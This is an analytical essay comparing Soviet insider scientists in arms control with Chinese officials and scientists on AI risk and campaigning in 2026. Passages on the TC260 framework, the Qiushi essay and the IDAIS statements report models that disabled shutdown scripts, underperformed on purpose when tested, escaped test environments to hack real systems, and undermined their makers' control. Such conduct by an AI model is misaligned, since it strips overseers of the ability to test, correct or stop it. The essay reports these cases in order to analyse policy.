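Chazov said that nobody could expect to survive a nuclear war. Time's *A new international campaign against nuclear war* points out that this conflicted with what some Soviet officials had implied. He and his colleagues could also deliver this message at home, which no independent group could do. Soviet and American doctors discussed the horrors of nuclear war live on national television. In July 1983, Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist on Velikhov's committee who presented a popular science programme, had Lown on his show to talk about the psychological effects of the nuclear threat. That December, the New York Times correspondent in Moscow thought such efforts had already strengthened the Soviet public's belief that nuclear war was not survivable.

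The message didn't require Chazov to criticise any Soviet weapon, and in practice the movement often agreed with Moscow. Lown, who was under no Soviet pressure, said he "welcomes and fully endorses" Gorbachev's halt to testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Doctors’ Group Gets Peace Prize*. Critics said the Soviet Union was using IPPNW for propaganda. But many Western campaigners also wanted a test ban, so Lown's support for it doesn't show that anyone was directing him.

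The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave IPPNW the Peace Prize in October 1985. In its *Press release* (1985), the committee attached particular importance to the fact that Soviet and American doctors had started the organisation together. The plan for Lown and Chazov to collect the prize drew attention to a letter that Chazov and other Soviet scientists had signed in 1973. The letter attacked Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and human rights campaigner who won the same prize in 1975. The Nobel organisation's article *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* quotes their description of Sakharov as a "tool for enemy propaganda".

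The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and nine other Christian Democratic leaders asked the Nobel committee not to give Chazov the prize. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kohl Joins Nobel Protest*, they said that the letter he had signed led to Sakharov's exile in 1980, but the seven years between the letter and the exile make a direct link doubtful. Reporters in Oslo pressed Chazov about his signature the day before the ceremony. "I did not expect questions on this subject," he said (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Time reported that a Soviet television journalist then collapsed, and that Lown and Chazov pulled off their jackets, jumped down from the platform and helped to resuscitate him.

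Signing such letters was common among senior Soviet scientists. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov's Friends & Foes, Dec '75* (2016) records that, after Sakharov won his prize, 72 members of the Academy signed a declaration printed in the government newspaper Izvestiya during a two-month press campaign against him. Refusing to sign could harm a scientist's career, so Chazov's signature may not have reflected his real opinion of Sakharov. Still, he signed what the party wanted in 1973 and would not take it back in Oslo in front of the world's press. That is a good reason to deny that he was independent, but his warnings about the medical effects of nuclear war matched those of Western doctors, so it gives little reason to think he was lying about them.

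### Sakharov's letter from Gorky

Sakharov had also been an insider, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he turned to campaigning for human rights. In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the authorities exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he lived under virtual house arrest for nearly seven years. His wife, Yelena Bonner, carried his statements to foreign reporters in Moscow. In December 1983, two days after Velikhov had told a forum in the US Senate that a nuclear freeze was a good first step, a senior member of the Soviet legislature said Sakharov was mentally ill and needed "moral calm" in Gorky.

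That summer the American journal Foreign Affairs had published *The Danger of Thermonuclear War*, a long letter from Sakharov to Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who supported the freeze (Sakharov, 1983). Sakharov described himself in the letter as one of the few independent participants in the Soviet discussion. He agreed with Drell that all-out nuclear war would be collective suicide and that the only sensible use for nuclear weapons was to deter a nuclear attack, but he drew conclusions that few peace campaigners would have welcomed.

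He argued that if the West could not reasonably threaten to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, it needed conventional forces as strong as the Soviet ones, which would be expensive. He also argued that because all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, an aggressor might start a limited one and expect its victim to give in before it escalated. To be safe, a country therefore had to match its enemy in the kinds of limited nuclear war the enemy might start, as well as be able to destroy it in reply.

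Sakharov worried most about large missiles in fixed silos, and he used the planned American MX missile to explain the danger. A hundred MX missiles could carry 1,000 warheads. If each warhead had a 60% chance of destroying a Soviet silo, and the Americans aimed two at each of 500 silos, 16% of the silos (0.4 × 0.4), or 80, would survive. The Americans would have used 100 missiles to destroy 420. In a crisis, a country that relied on such missiles would be tempted to fire them before it lost them.

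The Soviet Union had far more of these missiles than the United States, and Sakharov doubted that it would give up this lead for nothing. If the West had to spend a few billion dollars on the MX to change that, he wrote, "then perhaps this is what the West must do." He hoped the MX would only be a bargaining chip, and said the West should abandon it if Moscow really began destroying its own missiles. He was willing to accept another ten or fifteen years of the arms race if that made all-out war less likely.

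He also criticised the campaigns against NATO's missiles in Europe, writing that many protesters ignored the Soviet build-up that had led to NATO's decision and had made no demands on Moscow. This was unfair to END, which had made some. But news reached Gorky mostly through the Soviet press and foreign radio, and many Western marchers did direct their demands at Washington.

The letter shows that an independent voice on the other side may not be an ally. Sakharov wrote it only weeks after Batovrin of the Trust Group had come out against the MX, the American weapon that mattered most to the freeze campaign. Neither man was speaking for the government, and they disagreed about the missile. Supporters of the MX in Washington could accurately quote Sakharov in its favor, as long as they included his conditions.

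### The case for separating missile cuts from SDI

Gorbachev released Sakharov in December 1986, and Velikhov later said he had urged the party to bring Sakharov back. By then arms control talks had stalled. At a summit in Reykjavik that October, Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed cutting their long-range nuclear weapons by half, but Gorbachev would agree to cuts only in a package that also restricted SDI, and Reagan refused.

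In February 1987 Sakharov attended an international forum in Moscow that Velikhov had helped to organise. He knew the authorities would use his presence for propaganda, but decided that the chance to speak in public after so many years of silence was worth it. In his speeches, published in Time as *Of Arms and Reforms*, he called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. He argued that Moscow should drop the package, which made cuts in nuclear arms conditional on limits to SDI.

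Soviet negotiators feared that the United States might agree to cut missiles and then deploy a defence good enough to stop the few that were left. Sakharov thought this very unlikely, since SDI would lose popularity once disarmament began. If it happened anyway, the Soviet Union could stop its cuts, replace its silo missiles with mobile ones and build weapons to destroy the American satellites. This would cost no more than continuing the arms race. The Soviet Union therefore had a lot to gain from dropping the package and little to lose.

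Sakharov disagreed with the insiders about more than the package. He wanted the deepest cuts to fall on silo missiles, most of which were Soviet. He also considered a nuclear test ban a minor issue, although Gorbachev had stopped testing for eighteen months to promote one, Velikhov had built his best-known project around it, and Western campaigners had wanted one for decades. Velikhov and Kokoshin argued at length against some of his ideas. Pravda reported his criticism of SDI but not his wish to drop the package.

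Before the end of the month, Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. This became the treaty of December 1987, which eliminated 2,611 missiles, including the SS-20s. Nobody has shown whether Sakharov's advice persuaded him. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, gave the same advice in a memo that February, and the US Congress had been limiting SDI to research, which made it less frightening.

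Velikhov told Spencer that linking the missiles to SDI had been a mistake that wasted half a year. When she asked whether he had argued for ignoring SDI, he said no. He explained that the ministries and the Central Committee believed the Americans would build the system regardless, and that he had not been strong enough to overcome them. Sakharov, who had no post to protect, said in public what Velikhov would not. "I tried to work inside the system," Velikhov said to explain why he kept his distance from Sakharov in later years.

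### Whether the scientists changed Soviet policy

The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that these scientists influenced Soviet policy. In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) concludes that networks of scientists, doctors and campaigners across the two blocs sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet decisions. They brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged its leaders to respond moderately to American moves. He based this on Russian archives and interviews with people from both sides, including Velikhov.

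As Evangelista explained in an earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he compared issues on which these networks were active with issues on which they were not, and periods when the leadership was open to new ideas with periods when it was not. He also included cases in which Soviet policy did not become more moderate. The comparison runs from Khrushchev's decisions on nuclear testing, through the ABM Treaty under Brezhnev, to Gorbachev's cuts in conventional forces. In a favourable review, *Unarmed Forces* (2001), Abrams stressed that neither the test moratorium of 1985 nor Gorbachev's disarmament proposals at Reykjavik came from the defence and foreign ministries.

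Other scholars think such accounts leave out the main cause. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that researchers had produced dozens of complex models of the influence of ideas, including Evangelista's, but only a few basic accounts of the economic pressures on the Soviet Union. If Moscow could no longer afford the arms race, Gorbachev would have looked for a way out even without Velikhov. The scientists would then have mattered only because Gorbachev already wanted what they offered.

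Much evidence supports this view. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests three months before Velikhov suggested that foreigners might monitor the halt. The party refused to open Sary Shagan in 1987 but allowed it in 1989, although the lasers were equally weak both times. In September 1988 an American group that included von Hippel suggested that Moscow withdraw 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. Three months later Gorbachev announced a cut of 5,000. Von Hippel knew at the time that Soviet reformers were using him to gain foreign support for their proposals, which suggests that they had usually decided what they wanted before they asked him.

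The scientists also had some success under leaders who were much less interested in disarmament than Gorbachev. The ABM Treaty dates from Brezhnev's time. Velikhov took some credit for Andropov's decision in August 1983 to stop testing anti-satellite weapons, though he thought the Korean airliner disaster two weeks later ended the chance of anything more. Even Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race, needed technical advice on whether SDI would work and how to prove that a test site was silent. A leader who had listened only to the defence ministry might have spent heavily on a Soviet version of SDI. Evangelista's argument is convincing as an account of how scientists affected what a willing leader did, but much less so as an account of why he was willing.

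Much of the evidence comes from people who had reason to overstate their own importance, Velikhov above all. The documents Hoffman found are more reliable, and they show Velikhov winning some arguments and losing others. But they became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed, too late to help Western campaigners decide whether he was worth talking to.

Evangelista found that as the country became freer after 1989, the scientists could promote whatever policies they liked but were less successful at getting them adopted. Under the old system, it had often been enough to persuade the leader and a few people around him. Velikhov joined the Supreme Soviet hoping to reform the army, but Gorbachev gave control of the relevant committee to others. Velikhov told Spencer that his years there were "not very fruitful".

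## What the Chinese state says about AI risk and what it lets others organise

The Soviet Peace Committee defended whatever missile policy the Soviet Union had. Chinese officials are much readier to admit that AI could be dangerous, including the kind China is building. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, lists the speech as a hopeful sign in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It quotes Xi calling for better measures "to forestall loss of control", a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

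A campaigner can use these words to show that Xi takes the danger seriously. They are much weaker evidence that he would slow AI development, because he was talking about keeping AI under control, and a government can want that and still want more powerful AI as soon as possible.

### The official list of dangers

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control two years before that speech. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its drafters did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) drew attention to the passage that week. In the second edition, a year later, the drafters added that AI might make a sudden leap in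 intelligence before doing so. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control in that edition, as well as worries about the abuse of open-source models.

The standards committee TC260 published the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. The preface says AI is already beginning to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and urges vigilance in case progress outruns people's ability to predict and control it. The committee also collected examples from industry reports. Some models had refused a user's instruction to shut down and had disabled the shutdown script. Others had deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested. Others had broken out of a test environment to get a better score and hacked into real systems.

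Western campaigners cite the same kind of incident, and TC260 wants research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. But the framework's opening statement of principles gives development and security equal weight in one clause, then makes innovation the "first priority" in the next. The framework also isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), described it as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

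State Security Minister Chen Yixin, whose ministry handles espionage and counter-espionage, had published his own list of AI risks the day before, in a CAC magazine. The financial website JRJ summarised it in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's Minister of State Security: AI brings six major risks"):

1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
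2. Cyberattacks: new models make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws in software.
3. Espionage and leaks: foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly: the leading countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms, misused personal data and outdated laws make society harder to regulate.
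6. Warfare: the side with the better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield.

None of the six headings concerns AI that escapes human control. The fourth amounts to a complaint that China can't get enough advanced AI, and the sixth is arguably a reason to build more of it. Chen's remedies also promote AI development. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, new laws, and more research into Chinese chips and software. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

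Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of AI that makes hacking easier. He could also have cited a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had got around the controls on a British government test a month earlier.

A CAC official who briefed reporters on 1 September took a view closer to that of the Western campaigners. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI currently faces five kinds of security risk") reports that she wanted people to be highly alert to "extreme" loss of control, and pointed to recent cases in which models had attacked real systems. But she too listed foreign "technological hegemony" among the risks, and accused certain countries of inventing test results to smear other countries' models.

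All these worries fit under one Chinese word, *anquan*, which means both safety and security. On the framework's title page, TC260 translates it as "Safety" in the framework's name and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. In English, "safety" usually means protection from a machine that goes wrong and "security" means protection from an enemy who attacks, but a Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean either, or the survival of Communist rule. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) warns American negotiators that control of ideas and the security of the regime are central to what Beijing means by AI safety. The word's breadth may also help Chinese experts who worry about runaway AI, because they can raise the subject under a heading the party already approves.

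### Official replies to calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, the day before Chen's essay appeared, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk made similar calls that weekend. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, responded on the Monday that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive development".

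The news site Semafor headlined its report that day *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Guo's words were a little less definite, and he was responding to an unattractive offer. Amodei had written that global pacing would need China's cooperation. But in the same essay he warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and wanted America to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Amodei was in effect asking China to slow down and stay behind. We can't tell from Guo's answer how Beijing would respond to a proposal that treated both countries alike.

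Experts who spoke to The Guardian disagreed about how far apart the two sides were. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which summarised the interviews, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, had spent years narrowing the gap, and regarded AI as a matter of sovereignty. Gabriel Wagner, who studies Chinese AI policy, thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assumed, and pointed to the new framework's treatment of self-improving AI. They were answering different questions, Su about the pace of development and Wagner about the dangers.

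Beijing also has its own reasons to make the adversary argument. On 13 September President Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, said America was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official who privately favoured restraint would have struggled to explain that remark to colleagues.

The most alarming official language came two months later, in the 16 November issue of the party's theory journal, Qiushi. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. This warning is a single sentence in a long essay and comes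 after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, but Qing Yuan introduced it as more worrying than any of these.

The blogger jacquesthibs collected reactions to the essay in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers could take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. Either way, Qiushi would have been very unlikely to print the sentence if party leaders considered the subject forbidden, so Chinese experts can probably now discuss human extinction with less fear of breaking a taboo.

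In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), published separately on Qiushi's website on 27 November, Qing Yuan saw much the same problem as Western campaigners, that the technology keeps getting ahead of the rules. Qing Yuan proposed speeding up regulation, whereas a supporter of a pause would slow the technology. Qing Yuan wrote that governments should use AI to find and deal with risks sooner, leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and draw red lines that nobody may cross, but did not say where those lines should be.

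Qing Yuan also wanted countries to begin with subjects that are not politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust for harder ones. The Moscow Trust Group thought school holidays and televised debates could build trust in a similar way. Starting with easier subjects may be a good way to build trust, but it would delay limits on the most powerful models.

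Trump and Xi's agreement on AI is vague. When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", which Yaqiu Wang counts among the summit's few concrete results. They planned to discuss AI again on 24 September. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said they agreed "that we're going to do some joint guardrails", which suggests that the guardrails still did not exist six months after the first agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese account of the meeting was short and gave little more detail. In these remarks, neither Trump nor Bessent addressed how fast either country builds more powerful models.

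### What it takes to found a group

A Chinese citizen who wanted to ask for slower AI development could quote Xi and Qiushi on the danger, but founding a group to do so would be much harder. China's regulations on social organisations usually require two approvals. The founders must first persuade a government department or government-authorised body to sponsor and supervise the group. They can then apply to the civil affairs authorities to register it. An association of individuals needs at least 50 members. Officials can refuse an application if a similar association already exists in the same area, and can shut down a group that operates without registration.

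The need for a sponsor would be the main obstacle to a Chinese version of PauseAI. Most of the departments that know about AI are promoting it, and few officials would want to answer for a group that opposed a national priority. If a department did agree, it would supervise the group from the first day, and a group that needs its supervisor's approval to stay legal is unlikely to remain independent for long.

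Foreign campaigners can't easily make up for this. A law in force since January 2017 requires foreign non-governmental organisations to register an office with the police and find a Chinese sponsor, or to work through an approved Chinese partner on temporary projects. They may not fund or take part in political activities, and they generally may not recruit members in mainland China. Chinese citizens may not accept money from a foreign group that has neither registered nor filed its project with the police. Separate rules cover academic exchanges between universities and scientific institutes, so an American computer scientist can visit a laboratory in Beijing far more easily than PauseAI could open a branch there.

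The government has also suppressed the people who might have helped such a group. Yaqiu Wang writes that since Xi came to power in 2012 it has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. In July 2015, police across China began rounding up or questioning some 300 lawyers and their associates, and that December they detained staff from several labour groups in Guangdong province. Hardly any of these people worked on AI, but they knew how to take a case to court, publicise a complaint and organise people who were afraid.

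Wang compares this with the United States, where a worry about AI can pass from one organisation to another. Parents who believe a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide can find a lawyer and sue. Child safety groups take up the case, journalists report it, and legislators come under pressure to respond. Labour groups and environmental campaigners take up lost jobs and the power consumption of data centres in the same way. A Chinese parent can complain online, but has no independent network of campaigners, reporters and lawyers to take the complaint further.

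AI itself makes organising harder. People starting a campaign must find one another, communicate and meet, and Wang points out that surveillance makes each step more visible to the police. The KGB needed ten men outside a Moscow flat to watch a single meeting with foreign visitors. Facial recognition and automated monitoring of online messages require far fewer people, so the state can act before a group first meets.

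Wang names no Chinese group that campaigns for a pause or for safer AI. People may have tried to start one without her hearing of it, since censors can remove a post within minutes. But a campaign that nobody outside China has heard of can't serve as a counterpart for Western campaigners.

### Lao Dongyan and the limits of criticism

The best-known Chinese critic in Wang's account is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2019 she publicly criticised the use of facial recognition in the city's subway. She later objected to surveillance based on large collections of personal data and to a national online identity system the government proposed in 2024. She warned that both would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities quickly deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her.

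Lao had some of the qualities that campaigners look for in a counterpart. She was independent enough to contradict the government, and she could reach a large public until her account was suspended. People who agreed with her but had less secure jobs would have noticed that her post at one of the country's most prestigious universities did not protect her account.

However, Lao was criticising what the Chinese state does with AI, not warning that AI might escape human control. The other cases Wang lists did not involve such warnings either. Censors removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, or predicted that AI would lower the quality of creative work. In Shanghai in 2023, police questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade, and the next year the city restricted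 the festivities to designated places.

These cases show that criticising government policy on AI, or mocking the state's surveillance, is risky. They don't show that the authorities punish people for saying that superintelligence could be dangerous, and it would be odd if they did, since TC260 and Qiushi have both published such warnings. A public demand that China slow down would cite a danger the state acknowledges, but it would still be risky because it would ask the state to give up a policy it has pursued since at least 2017, when it set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

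Company staff are in a similar position. In America, much of the alarm in September 2026 came from inside the leading AI companies, including Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. A Chinese engineer with Coxon's opinions would have to consider risks beyond his job prospects before publishing them. Wang thinks Chinese executives have learned to be quiet. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, which they eventually blocked. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews.

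### Control or consent

Wang disputes the idea that China has no AI protest movement because few people want one. Surveys find that Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans are, but the public sees censored information and has no independent organisations to join, and business leaders depend on the state's goodwill. Under these conditions, people would appear content even if they were not. She concludes that American negotiators should not assume that Beijing's stated priorities cover everything that worries people in China.

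The summary above her article attributes the quiet to "control, not consent", but her claim in the article itself is more moderate and much easier to defend. She accepts that many Chinese users are pragmatic and happy with cheap, useful tools, and writes that the apparent order is "not simply" the result of enthusiasm. Repression makes the lack of protest nearly worthless as evidence of what people think. It shows neither that most people accept AI nor that a hidden majority opposes it, just as the small size of the Trust Group didn't show that a hidden majority wanted disarmament.

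Others think the warnings don't persuade many people in China. Lily Kuo's New York Times article, republished in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), says in a photo caption that predictions of an AI doomsday "feel remote and distinctly Western" to many in China. Kuo writes that while Silicon Valley fears an AI that nobody can stop, Beijing might respond by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible.

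China's government can shut down a whole region's internet, which gives it options that Washington lacks. Su also thought China's central control of infrastructure might help it in an emergency, though Carnegie researcher Leia Wang doubted that either government was ready for a real loss of control. The Chinese state's own experts also give some grounds for doubt. TC260's examples include models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, and Qing Yuan wrote that no single country can contain risks that spread so quickly across borders.

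The other common objection is that the warnings serve American interests. The state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay in an editorial the day after it appeared, and a Straits Times headline summed up the editorial as accusing him of a "Cold War" tactic. The Global Times prints what the party wants, so its editorial is poor evidence of public opinion. But a Chinese reader could reach the same conclusion from Amodei's own words, because he said he wanted democracies to keep a lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Czechs in the 1980s distrusted the word "peace" because their government used it so much, and many Chinese people may similarly distrust talk of AI catastrophe because they hear it from the heads of American companies that compete with Chinese ones.

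If ordinary Chinese people rarely talk about losing control of AI, scepticism or a lack of interest is a reasonable explanation, since the authorities tolerate some discussion of it. But scepticism can't explain why the people who do worry have no organisation, and state control probably does, because even a very unpopular cause usually has a few small groups in a country that allows them. In 2026 America had groups that wanted to halt AI altogether, while its president was calling the fear of extinction a "hoax".

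### The complaints that officials accept

The state allows people to complain about AI, within limits. Wang writes that worries about scams and lost jobs can appear in public, especially when people present them as a matter of responsible governance. The government sometimes acts on such concerns, and can do so quickly. For example, it has restricted chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent, a measure American parents' groups have had to fight for. But it decides which complaints to answer, and nobody outside the state can force it to deal with the rest.

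Official plans for AI governance mention the public. A television report on the website of the state broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on"), lists "social oversight" alongside government regulation, company responsibility and industry self-discipline. According to the report, government departments should improve the rules and monitor risks, companies should build safety into their products, and industry associations should share case studies and draft standards. The report doesn't describe what social oversight would involve, and nobody in it speaks for users or workers.

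Outsiders with technical skills have a clearer role. Reuters found that Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties and anticipate that outside researchers will test and audit open models. Senior scientists and policy advisers have gone furthest by setting up the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats it as China's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes.

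## Chinese scientists' warnings about AI

Some of the people who built the China AI Safety and Development Association have asked for much more than Chinese officials have. At least four senior Chinese scholars have joined a public call to prohibit superintelligence. They are insider scientists, as Velikhov was in Moscow, so Western campaigners who quote them need to know how independently they speak.

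### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have drafted five joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started the dialogues in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. IDAIS says the Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues, takes no money from AI companies.

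| Meeting | What the signatories wanted | Some Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | International coordination on advanced AI and an end to reckless competition | Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its makers, or that helps people build weapons of mass destruction | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, and the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu |
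| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify both sides' claims | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue, Fu, and Zhipu's chief scientist |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start | Fu (Yao and Xue also took part) |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks | Yao, Zhang |

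*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reproduces the Oxford text, whose signatories believed AI "may pose an existential risk". In Beijing they drew a parallel with the Cold War, when scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also compares the dialogues with the meetings of Cold War scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

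The Shanghai meeting dealt with AI that deceives people. Its signatories wrote that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They called for governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after a model's release, and for an international body to coordinate the red lines. Afterwards the participants presented the text to senior Chinese officials and company executives, as they had done in Beijing the year before. IDAIS, which organised the meetings, reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the proposed red lines, but enthusiasm at a meeting does not commit a government to anything.

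Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Bengio, Yao and Zhang: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") contains the full London text in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability above which developers must test a model before release and may have to delay it. They wanted a "legal compact" to enforce this because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. They mentioned loss of control only at the end, as one of the dangers still to come.

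The London text addresses terrorists and hackers, whom every government fears, so it may look safer for a Chinese scholar to sign than the earlier ones. But the signatories thought delays were particularly important for open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the developer can't take them back. Many leading Chinese companies release their models this way, and Xi promotes open-source AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had publicly defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings in February 2025. Yao and Zhang still signed, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms.

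### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Yao has been unusually blunt about the danger. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. A year later he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. His undergraduate programme at Tsinghua trains many of the people who build such models, including at some of China's leading AI start-ups.

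Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, has given similar warnings for longer. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that there was a risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". He said that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. Three years later he repeated the warning at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("Zeng Yi: the risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always been there"), from the news site Guancha, also quotes him as saying there that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI.

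Zeng had already signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked developers to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. When Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, asked him why, Zeng said that AI companies were all building large models but few talked about preventing the risks, and that people had begun experimenting too early and too aggressively. He thought six months would help but not be long enough. That May he also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

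The strongest demand came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Yao and Zhang signed it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zeng later said that he and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on AI policy, had joined it too.

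In February 2026 Zeng discussed the statement with Peng Fei, a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng said that safety had to come first, and that developers should not weaken a model's safeguards to make it more capable. He expected the usual way of teaching AI human values, in which people rate its answers, to fail with superintelligence. "It is better to slow down a bit," he said, than to rush into a situation that humanity could not reverse. He said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development, but he did not name China or any other such country. He also praised the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative and said it deserved worldwide support.

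Zeng hopes that scientists will eventually build a powerful, "super altruistic" AI with real empathy. He also hopes that people will become kinder to other species so that AI can learn from their example. A Western campaigner who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence would agree with him about the next few years but not about the long-term goal.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

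The association launched in Paris in February 2025 as a network of eight existing institutions. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists them as Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies connected with the industry ministry.

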